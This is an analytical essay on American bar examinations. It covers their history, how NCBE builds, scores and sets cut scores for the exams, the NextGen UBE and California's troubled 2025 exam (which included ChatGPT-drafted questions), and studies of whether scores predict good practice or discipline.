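The permanent board mattered as much as the written exam. New York set up its State Board of Law Examiners in 1894. The state's highest court appointed three examiners to three-year terms, and they tested candidates almost entirely in writing. Because one board set the same questions for the whole state, candidates could no longer look for a more lenient judge in another county. By 1901 seventeen states had boards of roughly this kind, fifteen of them created within the previous eleven years. Several also required a high school education or its equivalent.

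Pennsylvania followed in 1903. Before then, according to the Pennsylvania Board of Law Examiners' *First Bar Examination*, a law diploma or political influence could excuse a candidate from the final exam in some counties. The new exam had 60 short essay questions over two days, and 78 of the 97 people who took it passed. Stanford Law School dates California's first real admission requirements to 1909, and students there commonly took one year of law as part of a bachelor's degree and went straight into practice.

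Beasley and colleagues concluded that the new boards had appreciably improved the bar wherever they had operated long enough. Their evidence came from examiners talking to one another at a conference, and examiners are not neutral judges of their own exams. The committee did not compare lawyers' performance before and after the boards were set up. It reported that examiners valued the exams partly because they made candidates study more systematically, an argument that English reformers had also made. But in 1939 the dean of Duke's law school, whom Markovic quotes, doubted that bar exams had done much to improve legal education.

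Markovic argues that law school enrollment soared only once states replaced oral exams with written ones. The timing only loosely fits that claim. Enrollment rose from 3,517 in 1890 to about 9,600 in 1895, but New York's board, created in 1894, was only the fifth of the new kind. Harder exams probably helped the schools later, when more states had them. The first surge must have had other causes, such as growing demand for lawyers and the spread of higher education.

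In 1900, bar examiners from several states founded an annual conference to compare methods, and in 1931 they gained a permanent national organization, the National Conference of Bar Examiners. Until 1972, exams consisted mostly of essays that each state set for itself. That year the National Conference introduced the multiple-choice Multistate Bar Examination (MBE). It added a set of essay questions in 1988 and a practical task, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, in 1997. Since 2011 it has combined all three in the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), whose scores candidates can transfer between states. By 2024, 41 jurisdictions had adopted the UBE, though each still sets its own passing score.

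### Did exams arise because clerkship failed?

The usual account is partly true. Many clerks learned little, and reformers such as Silliman and Story said so publicly. Daniel Thies, who chairs the American Bar Association's council on legal education, told the ABA Journal in 2026 that an industrializing economy also needed more lawyers than law offices could train, and that the training would have been hard to standardize. His council accredits law schools, so he has a stake in the matter, but his explanation is plausible and doesn't assume that clerkship was bad training.

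But the account gets the order of events wrong as an explanation of the exam, because courts were already examining clerks in the eighteenth century. The designers of the new exams were reacting mainly to the old exams. Beasley and colleagues complained about unpaid, temporary examiners with no common standard, and did not treat the clerkship as the problem. In 1901, eastern states still generally required three years of clerkship or law school, including some states that had just reformed their exams. New Jersey even required law school graduates to spend at least another eighteen months in an office.

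In 1875, the New York association likewise targeted law graduates who had attended a year of lectures. Lawyers had tried to limit competition long before anyone proposed a written exam, and they could also use clerkship to do it. According to *How People Became Lawyers*, New York City's lawyers agreed in 1756 to take only their own sons as clerks for the next fourteen years.

Most states closed the law-office route by requiring a degree from a law school approved by the American Bar Association. Written exams alone would not have closed it, since a well-read clerk could take them as easily as a graduate could. Only nine jurisdictions required an approved degree in 1935, but forty-six did by 1979. The association condemned diploma privilege in 1921, and most states that had it dropped it over the following decades, partly to limit competition and, in some southern states, to keep out Black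 graduates. Only Wisconsin has kept the privilege in a general form. Most new lawyers now need both the degree and the exam, though nineteenth-century legislatures often accepted one in place of the other.

### Law-office study today

California and a few other states still let candidates prepare for the bar exam in a law office instead of a law school. Very few do, and most of them fail. The National Conference of Bar Examiners counted 60 who took a bar exam in 2013, of whom 17 (28 percent) passed. Graduates of approved law schools passed at a far higher rate.

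The gap is large but hard to interpret. With so few candidates, a handful of extra passes would change the rate noticeably. People who choose an office over a law school probably differ from law students in money, free time and earlier education. Law school also gives three years of practice at written exams about general legal principles, which an office that handles evictions, for example, does not. The figures show that law-office study is a poor way to prepare for the current bar exam, but they do not measure how well the 17 who passed served their clients, or how well the other 43 would have.

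Supervised work is also returning in another form. The ABA Journal reports that in the two years to 2026, six jurisdictions approved routes to a license that rely less on tests and more on skills learned in paid, supervised work. Candidates must still have a law degree. They are also expected to deal with clients and take responsibility for cases. Deborah Jones Merritt, an emerita law professor at Ohio State, told the magazine she doubted that early clerks did much of either. Oregon also requires the supervising lawyers to take training.

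## How a bar exam turns answers into a pass or a fail

Once a state had a single written exam, candidates could no longer look for a more lenient judge, but the examiners still had to decide what to ask and how many right answers were enough to pass. Most states now rely on the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) for this. Its NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) began to replace the older UBE in July 2026. Much of the process is careful measurement, but setting the cut score, the minimum score needed to pass, is partly a policy decision.

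### From a survey of lawyers to a set of questions

Designing a bar exam starts with a practice analysis, also called a job analysis. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes the one used for the NextGen exam, a 2019 survey with usable answers from 14,846 lawyers. Each lawyer rated part of a list of 179 tasks on how often lawyers in their first three years perform them and how much they matter. A common rule is to consider a task for the exam only if at least half of new lawyers perform it.

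Spotting the issues in a client's case and researching case law ranked near the top for frequency, while running a trust account, which holds clients' money, ranked near the bottom. A rule based on frequency can therefore leave out rare tasks in which a lawyer's mistake does great harm.

No national register of lawyers exists, so NCBE surveyed volunteers instead of a random sample. Only 21 percent of them were new lawyers. The rest had worked with or supervised new lawyers, though the two groups gave similar ratings. Respondents also placed integrity, which is assessed in the character check instead of the exam, among the most important qualities. NCBE conceded that integrity is hard to teach and even harder to test reliably.

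Expert panels turn the ratings into a blueprint, which sets the subjects, the skills and the weight of each. Drafters then write questions to fit the blueprint, and NCBE tests new questions on real candidates before counting them toward scores. On the MBE, 25 of the 200 questions are unscored trials.

Examiners look mainly at two statistics for each question. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answer correctly, so a high number means an easy question. Discrimination measures whether candidates who get the question right also do well on the whole test. If Ruth's question about the late delivery had negative discrimination, weaker candidates would get it right more often than stronger ones. This might happen because the answer key is wrong or because careful readers saw a complication the drafter missed.

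### Grading, equating and adding up

States grade the written answers themselves. On the older UBE, graders rank each essay against others from the same state. The written scores are then converted to the MBE's scale so that candidates in a strong group are not penalized for being ranked against each other. On the NextGen exam, two graders independently award points against a list of what a good answer contains. If their scores differ too much, they discuss the answer or a senior grader decides.

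Equating adjusts scores for the difficulty of a particular set of questions. One way to do this is to repeat some questions from an earlier exam. Suppose the February and July candidates do equally well on the repeated questions, but the February group averages 120 right answers on the whole test and the July group only 116. The two groups seem equally able, so the July test was probably about four questions harder. A candidate with 116 right answers in July should therefore get the same scaled score as one with 120 in February. The repeated questions have to stay secret, because if the July candidates had already seen them, they would seem more able than they were and the examiners would overestimate the difficulty of the rest of the test.

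NCBE also uses the Rasch model, a formula that puts candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. If her ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is about 73 percent. Once examiners know how difficult each question is, they can estimate a candidate's ability from her answers to whichever questions she received.

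The last step before the decision is to add up the parts. *UBE® Passing Scores by State*, a guide from the test-preparation company Kaplan, gives the UBE's weights as 50 percent for the MBE, 30 percent for the essays and 20 percent for the practical tasks, on a 400-point scale. A good result on one part can make up for a poor result on another. Ruth might earn 150 of the 200 points for multiple choice and 116 of the 200 for written work. Her total of 266 would pass in New York, as would 133 on each half, and no one could tell from the total that she writes badly.

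### Setting the cut score

For multiple-choice questions, examiners often use a method that William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of the minimally qualified candidate, someone who only just deserves a license. Each judge then estimates what percentage of such candidates would answer each question correctly. The table shows invented estimates for a five-question test.

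| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Hearsay | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Negligence | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Police search | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 340 | 315 | 305 | 320 |

The averages add up to 320 percent, so the judges expect a minimally qualified candidate to get 3.2 of the 5 questions right. On a 100-question test with the same mix, the cut score would be 64. Judge A alone would have set it at 68 and Judge C at 61, so the cut score depends on which judges are chosen.

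NCBE used a modified version for the NextGen exam in May 2025. According to Schwartz (2025), who runs its psychometrics department, 84 panelists from 40 jurisdictions made estimates, discussed them and then made a second set. For the written tasks, they picked real answers that they thought just deserved to pass, without knowing the graders' scores. On the last day, they stated which cut scores and failure rates they would find reasonable, a check known as the Hofstee method.

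Schwartz correctly calls the exam criterion-referenced, meaning that it has no predetermined pass rate. But a panel that checks its standard against an acceptable failure rate lets the number of failures influence the standard. The check is sensible because panels in other fields have sometimes set standards that were too harsh or too lenient.

Kara Smith (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, writes that judges often start out picturing an ideal lawyer, and that facilitators had to bring them back to what public protection requires. The panel settled on someone who can handle routine or uncontested matters with minimal supervision but needs supervision to judge the strength of a case or write complex court documents. That minimum is lower than what a law license allows, since Ruth could take on a contested case alone in her first week.

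### One exam, several standards

NCBE only recommends cut scores, and each jurisdiction sets its own. In July 2026, jurisdictions still using the older UBE required 260 to 270 points, according to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026). Minnesota and Utah required 260, New York and Illinois 266, and Texas and Pennsylvania 270. If Ruth scored 265, she would pass in Minnesota but fail in New York with the same answers.

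The exam's statistics cannot show which state's cut score is right, because states can reasonably differ about how many false passes to tolerate. States also change their cut scores. FindLaw reports that five states lowered their UBE cut scores in 2023, and that Washington later lowered its own by six points retroactively, so that people who had failed since 2020 could reapply if their original scores met the new standard.

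Small changes to the cut score, the minimum needed to pass, affect many people. *Simulation of the Impact of Different Bar Exam Cut Scores* (2020), by the State Bar of California, the agency that licenses the state's lawyers, reanalyzed 143,198 exams taken between 2009 and 2019. Lowering the cut score from 1440 to 1390 would have raised the pass rate from 45 to 53 percent. The number of people who ever passed would have risen by only 5.8 percent, because many who failed under the higher standard passed on a later attempt, after a delay and another exam fee. California has since adopted 1390. Determining whether a higher cut score reduces later misconduct would require evidence from disciplinary records.

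### Luck near the cut score

The standard error determines how often people near the cut score get the wrong result. Suppose the standard error is 10 points, the cut score is 266, and Ruth's true level, the average she would get over many equivalent exams, is 256. She passes if error adds at least 10 points to her score, which is one standard error. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, that happens about 16 percent of the time, and each retake gives her another chance. A candidate whose true level is 276 fails equally often. The chance of passing is 50 percent at a true level of 266 and about 2 percent at 246.

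The NextGen exam is scored from 500 to 750 and has a standard error of 11.54 points, according to NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). A candidate whose true level is 10 points below the cut score would therefore pass about 19 percent of the time. NCBE recommends a cut score between 610 and 620, a range narrower than one standard error, so the exam can barely distinguish a candidate at one end from a candidate at the other. Yet when 1,500 people completed a full trial in January 2026, 61 percent reached 610 and 47.5 percent reached 620, so a state's choice within that range would have decided the result for about one candidate in seven.

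### The NextGen UBE

The new exam covers eight subjects, including contracts, evidence and criminal law, and seven skills, including legal research, client counseling and negotiation. NCBE cut the testing time from twelve hours to nine and will add family law in 2028 (NCBE, 2026). The 120 standalone multiple-choice questions count for 49 percent of the score, six sets of questions, each about one client's situation, count for 21 percent, and three longer practical tasks count for 30 percent. Candidates must know some rules from memory and can look up others in material provided with the question. The exam is closer to legal practice than the MBE, but it still tests counseling and negotiation only through answers that candidates choose or type on a screen.

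NCBE tested the exam in stages, including a field test with more than 4,000 students and recent graduates in January 2024 and a full-length prototype with more than 2,000 people that October. After the January 2026 trial, NCBE concluded that the exam was ready and that "it works." Most of its evidence concerns scoring and consistency. Reliability was 0.90 for the prototype and 0.87 for the trial, which is a little below the 0.9 that Kane prefers for serious decisions. The standard error hardly changed, and scores in the trial group were less spread out, which by itself lowers reliability, so the drop is less worrying than it looks.

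The grading results are weaker. On the longer tasks, which carry almost a third of the weight, two graders agreed on 95 percent of answers in the prototype but 77 percent in the trial. NCBE still described agreement as strong overall. Teams that met regularly to compare their grading disagreed much less, so the problem may be fixable. As with other licensing exams, the main support for NCBE's claim that a pass represents readiness for practice is evidence that the exam's content matches what practice requires.

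To relate the new scale to the old one, NCBE (2025) also matched old cut scores of 260 to 270, point for point, to new ones of 610 to 620, partly using people who had taken both exams. In the January trial, old scores corresponded to lower new scores than this mapping predicted, so the new cut scores might be harder to reach. NCBE attributed the difference to low effort on a test that did not count. That is plausible, since the participants had taken their real bar exam six months earlier, but it also means that the trial could not confirm the mapping.

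Ten jurisdictions gave the NextGen bar exam for the first time in July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 of about 3,318 registrants completed it. Another 647 could not take it because of a network failure at a convention center in Yakima, Washington. Sites in Maryland and Missouri also had problems. NCBE blamed the sites' networks and said its platform had "performed as designed." Mehta, in *The First ‘NextGen’ Bar Exam in July Had Some Major Issues*, attributes an hour's delay in Maryland to software and holds NCBE responsible for the failures more generally.

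Knowing where the fault lay helps to fix it, but NCBE had promised a working system as well as good questions. In the January trial, staff had deliberately cut internet connections during some sessions, and no one lost any answers, but most of the Yakima candidates could not start the exam. Washington offered them a makeup exam in September, a place in the February 2027 exam or a refund.

The first results do not suggest that the new cut scores are harsher, and the new standard may even be slightly easier. Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri switched to the new exam with cut scores equivalent to their old ones under the mapping. According to NCBE's figures, the pass rate rose between July 2025 and July 2026 from 58 to 63 percent in Connecticut and from 63 to 69 percent in Maryland, and fell from 79 to 77 percent in Missouri. Over the same period, it fell in 29 of the 34 jurisdictions that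 gave the older UBE in July 2026 and reported results for both years. However, three states are a small sample, and their candidates change from year to year. More states will switch in 2027, and the older exam ends in February 2028.

### California's February 2025 exam

California tried to replace the MBE with its own questions, and the attempt failed on the first exam. The State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, gives the fullest account. The State Bar had hired Kaplan to write multiple-choice questions and planned to add some from its exam for first-year law students. In late October 2024, about four months before the exam, staff found that they had too few questions on some topics. They asked ACS Ventures, the consultant that analyzes the exam's statistics, to write more, and ACS drafted them with ChatGPT.

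ACS edited the format of these questions but did not check their legal accuracy. Subject experts and panels of lawyers and law teachers were responsible for that, and the panels did not know where any question came from. Staff did not clearly tell the State Bar's leaders about the arrangement. ACS later analyzed how well its own questions had performed.

| Source of questions | On the exam | Negative discrimination | Share |
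|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 9 | 8% |
| First-year exam | 54 | 2 | 4% |
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 6 | 21% |

The State Bar of California stressed that the ChatGPT questions it scored had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for Kaplan's. But it calculated those averages after removing the worst questions, which included a much larger share of ChatGPT's than of Kaplan's. The sample of 29 ChatGPT questions is also small and came from hurried use of 2024 software, so it is weak evidence of how well current AI could draft questions.

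The questions needed a proper trial, whoever wrote them. California had tried out only 35 of its 200 questions, in a study the previous November, so it discovered most of the bad ones after using them on the real exam. It left 29 questions out of the scoring, including some from each of the three sources. An expert had flagged some of the 29 as possibly inaccurate before the exam, but staff had already loaded them into the testing software and could not revise them.

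That software, from the company Meazure Learning, also failed. About two-thirds of the 4,231 candidates took the exam remotely. In a survey that 66 percent of candidates answered, 96 percent of respondents reported a technical problem during the written part, and 79 percent said their typing appeared late on the screen. More than half said the platform crashed or froze during the multiple-choice part.

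The State Bar could not reliably work out how much the faults had hurt each person, so it made broad adjustments. It used the Rasch model and a related one to estimate scores for missing answers, which affected 382 people on the multiple-choice part and 45 on the written part. It also lowered the cut score. A panel had judged that a minimally competent lawyer should get 129 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions right. The consultant recommended 120, which fit earlier pass rates better, and the examiners' committee reduced it to 114 to make up for the disruption. Adding 420 points for the written part gave a total cut score of 534, which the state's supreme court approved. The consultant had recommended a total of 560.

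According to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2025 Bar Exam Results*, 55.9 percent of candidates passed, the highest rate for a spring exam since 1965. The agency pointed to higher written scores than in previous years. The candidates may have been stronger, but the lower cut score also helped, and the pass rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The State Bar later changed how it combined essay grades, and another 230 people passed, according to *California Bar Exam Score Changes Push 230 Takers Over Passing Line*. Candidates sued, and the State Bar sued Meazure Learning.

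The court ordered a return to in-person testing and the MBE for July 2025. In February 2026, 31 percent of California's candidates passed. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, Scheer (2025), a member of NCBE's board, wrote that NCBE had not used AI to write or score any live questions and would give states at least a year's notice before doing so. NCBE does not publish performance statistics for individual MBE questions, so outsiders cannot check how much better those questions are than the ones California wrote.

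## Whether bar exam scores predict good practice

A bar exam with sound questions and consistent grading can still be a poor guide to how well its candidates will serve clients. Checking this requires comparing exam results with later work. Montague Crackanthorpe had only his own impressions of the English bar, and until recently hardly anyone had better evidence. American researchers have since asked supervisors and judges to rate new lawyers, and have checked whether people who struggled with the exam get into more trouble afterwards. On the whole, lawyers with better exam results do slightly better, but the difference may have little to do with what the exam tests.

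### The Nevada study

The most direct evidence comes from Nevada. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) emailed 1,414 lawyers who had joined the state's bar after taking its exam between 2014 and February 2020, and got usable responses from 524, or 37 percent. The state bar supplied the scores from each person's first attempt, whether or not they passed. Participants named two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess their work, and 469 also rated themselves.

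The raters used scales developed by two Berkeley professors, Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck. Shultz and Zedeck interviewed law teachers, students and alumni and identified 26 skills of effective lawyers, such as reasoning through a problem, finding the relevant facts and writing clearly. They collected examples of lawyers' behavior at different levels of each skill, and asked 9,555 alumni whether the examples matched the levels. Raters could therefore choose among descriptions of behavior instead of giving a general mark out of five. In Nevada, outside raters scored all 26 skills, and participants scored themselves on five.

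The table shows how much higher lawyers with better exam results were rated. The first row compares those who passed on their first attempt with those who failed it. The other rows give the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a score. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time.

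| First-attempt result | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Variation explained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1% | 1% | 5%* | 6% | 12% |
| Overall score | 1%* | 0% | 2%* | 4%* | 12% |
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 2%* | 0% | 2%* | 3% | 10% |
| Performance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Nevada essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3%* | 2% |
| Ethics essay | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

Scott and colleagues adjusted the rating differences for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The last column shows simpler comparisons without those adjustments. The researchers concluded that the relationships were too small to matter in practice, and that Nevada's scores were not a valid basis for predicting how effective a lawyer would be.

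David Faigman, the dean of UC Law SF, co-wrote the study and had criticized California's high cut score in a 2017 newspaper article, according to UC Law SF (2025). Richard Trachok, who also co-wrote it, chaired the Nevada Board of Bar Examiners, so the study reflected badly on his own board's exam. In Nevada Lawyer (2023), the two wrote that relying on the exam as the sole test of minimum competence had been a mistake.

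The performance test is the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work, yet its scores explained at most 3 percent of the variation in ratings, while the multiple-choice scores explained up to 10 percent. This doesn't show that realistic tasks are less relevant, because a performance test contains only one or two tasks. A candidate's score therefore depends heavily on which tasks come up, and a score that depends so much on luck cannot correlate strongly with any other measure.

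The result complicates the case for the reform that followed. A state commission recommended a test of foundational subjects, a Nevada performance test and a period of supervised practice. Weatherford (2025) reports in *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* that the state's supreme court approved a new three-part licensing exam in May 2025. Scott and colleagues suggest that tasks written for Nevada might predict good practice better than the national ones did. That is possible, but their data support the criticism of the old exam more strongly than they support its replacement.

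### How strong a correlation of 0.35 is

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one that the other explains. If exam results explain 12 percent of the variation in ratings, the correlation is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. If scores and ratings both follow a bell-shaped curve, about 61 percent of the lawyers in the top half on the exam would then get above-average ratings, compared with 39 percent of those in the bottom half. An employer could not rely on that to judge one applicant, but it would make a visible difference over thousands of admissions.

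However, the 12 percent is the highest figure across the combinations of two overall measures and four groups of raters. For some combinations, the relationship was close to zero. Peers gave almost the same ratings to lawyers with high and low scores.

The percentages in the table also make the relationships look smaller than they are. Scott and colleagues divided each change in points by 5, the top of the scale, so the 4 percent for judges means 0.2 points. Nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5, so 0.2 points is about a tenth of the range that raters used. For self-ratings, the standard deviation was 0.44 points, so a 1 percent rise, or 0.05 points, was about a ninth of a standard deviation. Scott and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range and still consider the effects small, which seems right for self-ratings and peer ratings but is more debatable for judges' ratings.

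The ratings are imperfect. Participants chose their own raters and presumably avoided anyone who thought badly of them. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer. Within each group of raters, the ratings of all 26 skills were so closely correlated that they amounted to one general impression. Such errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is. But a supervisor may know that a new colleague failed the exam the first time and think less of her for it, which would make the exam look more predictive than it is. The study can't show which effect was larger.

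Everyone in the sample had eventually passed. This creates range restriction, the weakening of a measured correlation when people with low scores are missing. The remaining scores are bunched together, so a real relationship is harder to see. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would have been among all candidates:

R = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the sample, u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation in the sample, and R is the corrected correlation. Suppose first-attempt scores vary 1.3 times as much among all candidates as among the participants, which is only a guess. The highest Nevada correlation then becomes:

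0.35 × 1.3 ÷ √(1 − 0.1225 + 0.1225 × 1.69) = 0.455 ÷ 1.041 = 0.44

The exam would then explain about 19 percent of the variation in ratings instead of 12 percent. The correction makes little difference when the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.10 would rise only to 0.13, and a correlation of zero would not change. The correction also assumes that the relationship stays linear among people who never passed, and nobody has observed whether it does.

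Because the researchers used first-attempt scores, their sample includes 84 people, or 16 percent, who failed the first time. About half of them got ratings at or above the average, and Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the exam predicts no better below the cut score than above it. But all 84 had studied again and passed before they were rated. Their ratings therefore don't show how they would have practiced if they had been licensed with their failing scores, or how people who never pass would practice.

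Some reformers claim more than the study found. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) cites it to support the claim that exam performance does not predict whether someone will be an effective or ethical lawyer. But in Nevada, higher scores were weakly associated with higher ratings from supervisors and judges. Research on ethics, which relies on disciplinary records, has produced conflicting results.

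### Failed attempts and later discipline

Jeffrey Kinsler, a law professor at Belmont University, compared bar exam and disciplinary records for 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee. According to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018), he found that the more attempts lawyers needed to pass, the more likely they were to face discipline. Those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Kinsler argues that the habits that make people fail the exam, such as studying poorly, later make them neglect their clients. If he is right, the exam may protect clients partly by selecting for diligence, although its sponsors say it measures something else.

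Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, studied California, where the debate was about the cut score. They used a computer script to collect the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted from 1975 to 2016. Of these, 2.7 percent had been disbarred, had resigned with charges pending or had some other public record of discipline. Almost none had been disciplined in their first ten years of practice. The share with a record of discipline then rose steadily, to about 5 percent after 35 years.

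Anderson and Muller estimated an average bar exam score for each law school from its students' results on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They gave every graduate of the school that average because they did not have individual bar exam scores. Where the real averages were public, the estimates were close. For Stanford, the estimate was 1605 and the real average was 1620. They then modeled the chance of discipline over a 35-year career for 104,992 lawyers.

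| Estimated score | Chance of discipline within 35 years |
|---|---|
| 1552.5 (average for people who pass the first time) | 3.7% |
| 1440 (the cut score at the time) | 8.8% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1330 | 19% |

Even an accurate school average does little to identify which graduates scored well. The model distinguished lawyers only by school and years of practice, so any other difference between graduates of less selective schools and those of Stanford could produce the same pattern. One likely candidate is the kind of practice they enter, because lawyers who work alone or in small firms account for most discipline. Every lawyer in the data had also passed under the rules of the time, so the 19 percent figure comes from lawyers who passed after attending schools with low averages. California had never admitted people with a score of 1330, so researchers could not study how they would practice.

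Anderson and Muller tried to avoid the first of these problems with a check that used no LSAT scores. Most people who join the California bar in December have just passed on their first attempt, while most who join in June have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 percent of the December group and 9.1 percent of the June group had faced discipline. After correcting for the repeat takers in the December group and the first-time passers in the June group, Anderson and Muller calculated rates of about 3.8 percent for people who passed the first time and over 12 percent for those who had failed. This is better evidence than the main model, and it agrees with the Tennessee findings. It still doesn't show that lack of legal knowledge caused the discipline, and Anderson and Muller make no claim about cause.

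Anderson and Muller's figures also imply that lowering the cut score would increase discipline less than their paper's title suggests. In California's own simulation, a cut score of 1390 would have raised the number of people who ever passed by 5.8 percent, adding 58 lawyers for every 1,000 under the old standard. By Anderson and Muller's equation, a lawyer who scored 1390 has about a 13 percent chance of discipline over 35 years, so about 7 of the 58 would face it and 51 would not. The overall discipline rate would rise from about 5 percent to 5.4 percent. Whether the lower score is worthwhile depends partly on how many people would otherwise go without a lawyer. An article in The Bar Examiner points out that most research on licensing covers screening and public protection but not access to lawyers.

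A 2013 study of Connecticut lawyers by Leslie Levin and two colleagues found that failing the bar exam predicted discipline even after they controlled for information from the character check. The blog Excess of Democracy highlights this result in a list of bar exam studies and notes that the model left out law school rank and grades. When the researchers included rank and grades, failing the exam no longer made a significant difference. Anderson and Muller reply that grades are an excellent predictor of exam scores. That is a reasonable defense of the statistics, but it suggests that a state that already knew a candidate's grades would learn little more about the risk of discipline from the exam.

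Grades and exam scores are not interchangeable, though. Markovic cites a New York study in which the correlation between them was 0.68 after adjustment for each school's selectivity, so more than half of the variation in exam scores was unrelated to grades.

### Comparing states with different rules

Researchers can also compare states instead of individual lawyers. If a high cut score protects the public, states with high cut scores should have fewer complaints against lawyers. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) tested for this pattern in disciplinary data from up to 48 jurisdictions between 2013 and 2018. It found no relationship between the cut score and the number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions. Winick worked at Monterey College of Law, which had campaigned for a lower cut score in California.

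The comparison could easily have missed a real effect, because states discipline lawyers at very different rates. In 2019, Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about one lawyer in a hundred, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island, and cut scores can't explain a gap that large. Also, if California's pattern holds elsewhere, most lawyers who faced discipline between 2013 and 2018 had joined the bar at least ten years earlier, some of them under a different cut score. The study is decent evidence that a high cut score has no dramatic effect on discipline, but it can't rule out a modest one.

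Unlike other states, Wisconsin still has diploma privilege, so its lawyers who never took a bar exam can be compared with those who did. Markovic found that complaints against Wisconsin lawyers were about as common as in other jurisdictions, and that the state charged its lawyers with misconduct less often than most. Within Wisconsin, lawyers admitted through the privilege and those admitted by exam were publicly disciplined at the same rate.

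The comparison within Wisconsin is more useful because the same authorities investigate both groups. But the groups differ in more than the exam. Diploma privilege covers graduates of Wisconsin's own law schools, so the people who take the exam have mostly studied elsewhere and may also do different kinds of work. Markovic concludes that the exam requirement has no effect on misconduct. His figures make a large effect unlikely, but to show that there is none, he would need two groups that differed only in the exam.

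In the 1980s, Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia each ended diploma privilege for graduates of one law school in the state. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compared graduates of these schools licensed before the change with those licensed after it, then compared the difference with the trend in nearby states that had kept their rules. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole region, such as stricter enforcement.

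The bar exam seemed to make no difference to public sanctions in lawyers' first ten years. By then, 1.7 percent of those licensed without the exam had been publicly sanctioned, and estimates for those who passed it ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 percent. A gap appeared only in the second decade. Rozema concludes that the exam requirement reduced the share of lawyers sanctioned within 25 years from 5.1 to 3.9 percent (reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema*, 2021).

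The delay is odd if the exam protects clients from lawyers who don't know enough law to begin practice, because their mistakes ought to show up early, before experience has filled the gaps in their knowledge. Part of the explanation may be that too few lawyers face discipline in their first decade for a small difference to be visible. Or the exam may select for something more lasting than legal knowledge, such as diligence.

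The size of the reduction is also hard to explain by exclusion alone. Markovic cites an estimate that 95 percent of graduates from accredited law schools eventually pass. If the new exams kept out 5 percent of graduates and did nothing else, about 28 percent of those people would have had to receive a sanction within 25 years to account for the drop from 5.1 to 3.9 percent. That seems far too high. Perhaps these four states failed more people than that, or perhaps studying for the exam made those who passed better lawyers. Rozema also points out that the states changed other rules at about the same time, such as introducing an ethics exam and altering the treatment of applicants with felony convictions. His estimate therefore measures the combined effect of the bar exam and these other changes in four small states.

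Rozema's is still the best discipline study because it does not depend on comparing people who passed easily with people who struggled. It suggests that requiring an exam, along with the other changes, kept about one lawyer in 80 from being publicly sanctioned over 25 years.

### What a disciplinary record measures

All these studies treat discipline as a sign of bad lawyering, but it is a poor one, partly because it is rare. American authorities disciplined about a quarter of 1 percent of lawyers in 2019 and disbarred only a fifth of those. As Scott and colleagues observe, a measure on which nearly everyone gets the same result can't separate good lawyers from mediocre ones. Even among California lawyers who had failed the bar exam at least once, the group with the worst record, about seven in eight went 35 years without public discipline.

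Authorities also depend largely on complaints to find misconduct. A client will probably notice if a lawyer misses a court date, but may never learn that the lawyer overlooked a good defense. Lawyers who work for individuals attract more complaints than those who work for companies or government offices, regardless of ability, and prosecutors rarely face sanctions for misconduct. Two equally careful lawyers may therefore face quite different risks of discipline.

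Most discipline also has little to do with legal knowledge. In Connecticut, only 4 percent of violations concerned the duty of competence, according to Markovic. The common violations involved poor communication, lack of diligence, fees, conflicts of interest and the handling of clients' property. Karp (2020) likewise finds that failure to provide competent representation is not a major source of complaints or discipline in Illinois.

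If few sanctions concern competence, the evidence on both sides is weaker. A study that finds no link between the exam and discipline doesn't show that the exam fails to measure competence, and the results from Kinsler and from Anderson and Muller don't show that it succeeds. At most, they show that people who fail the exam are more likely to have some trait, or end up in some kind of practice, that leads to sanctions.

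### The examiners' reply

Before any of these studies appeared, Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, rejected the idea of checking the exam against lawyers' later careers. In a 2009 column in the organization's magazine, The Bar Examiner, she wrote that the exam identifies people who are competent when they take it and, unlike the LSAT, is not meant to predict their future performance.

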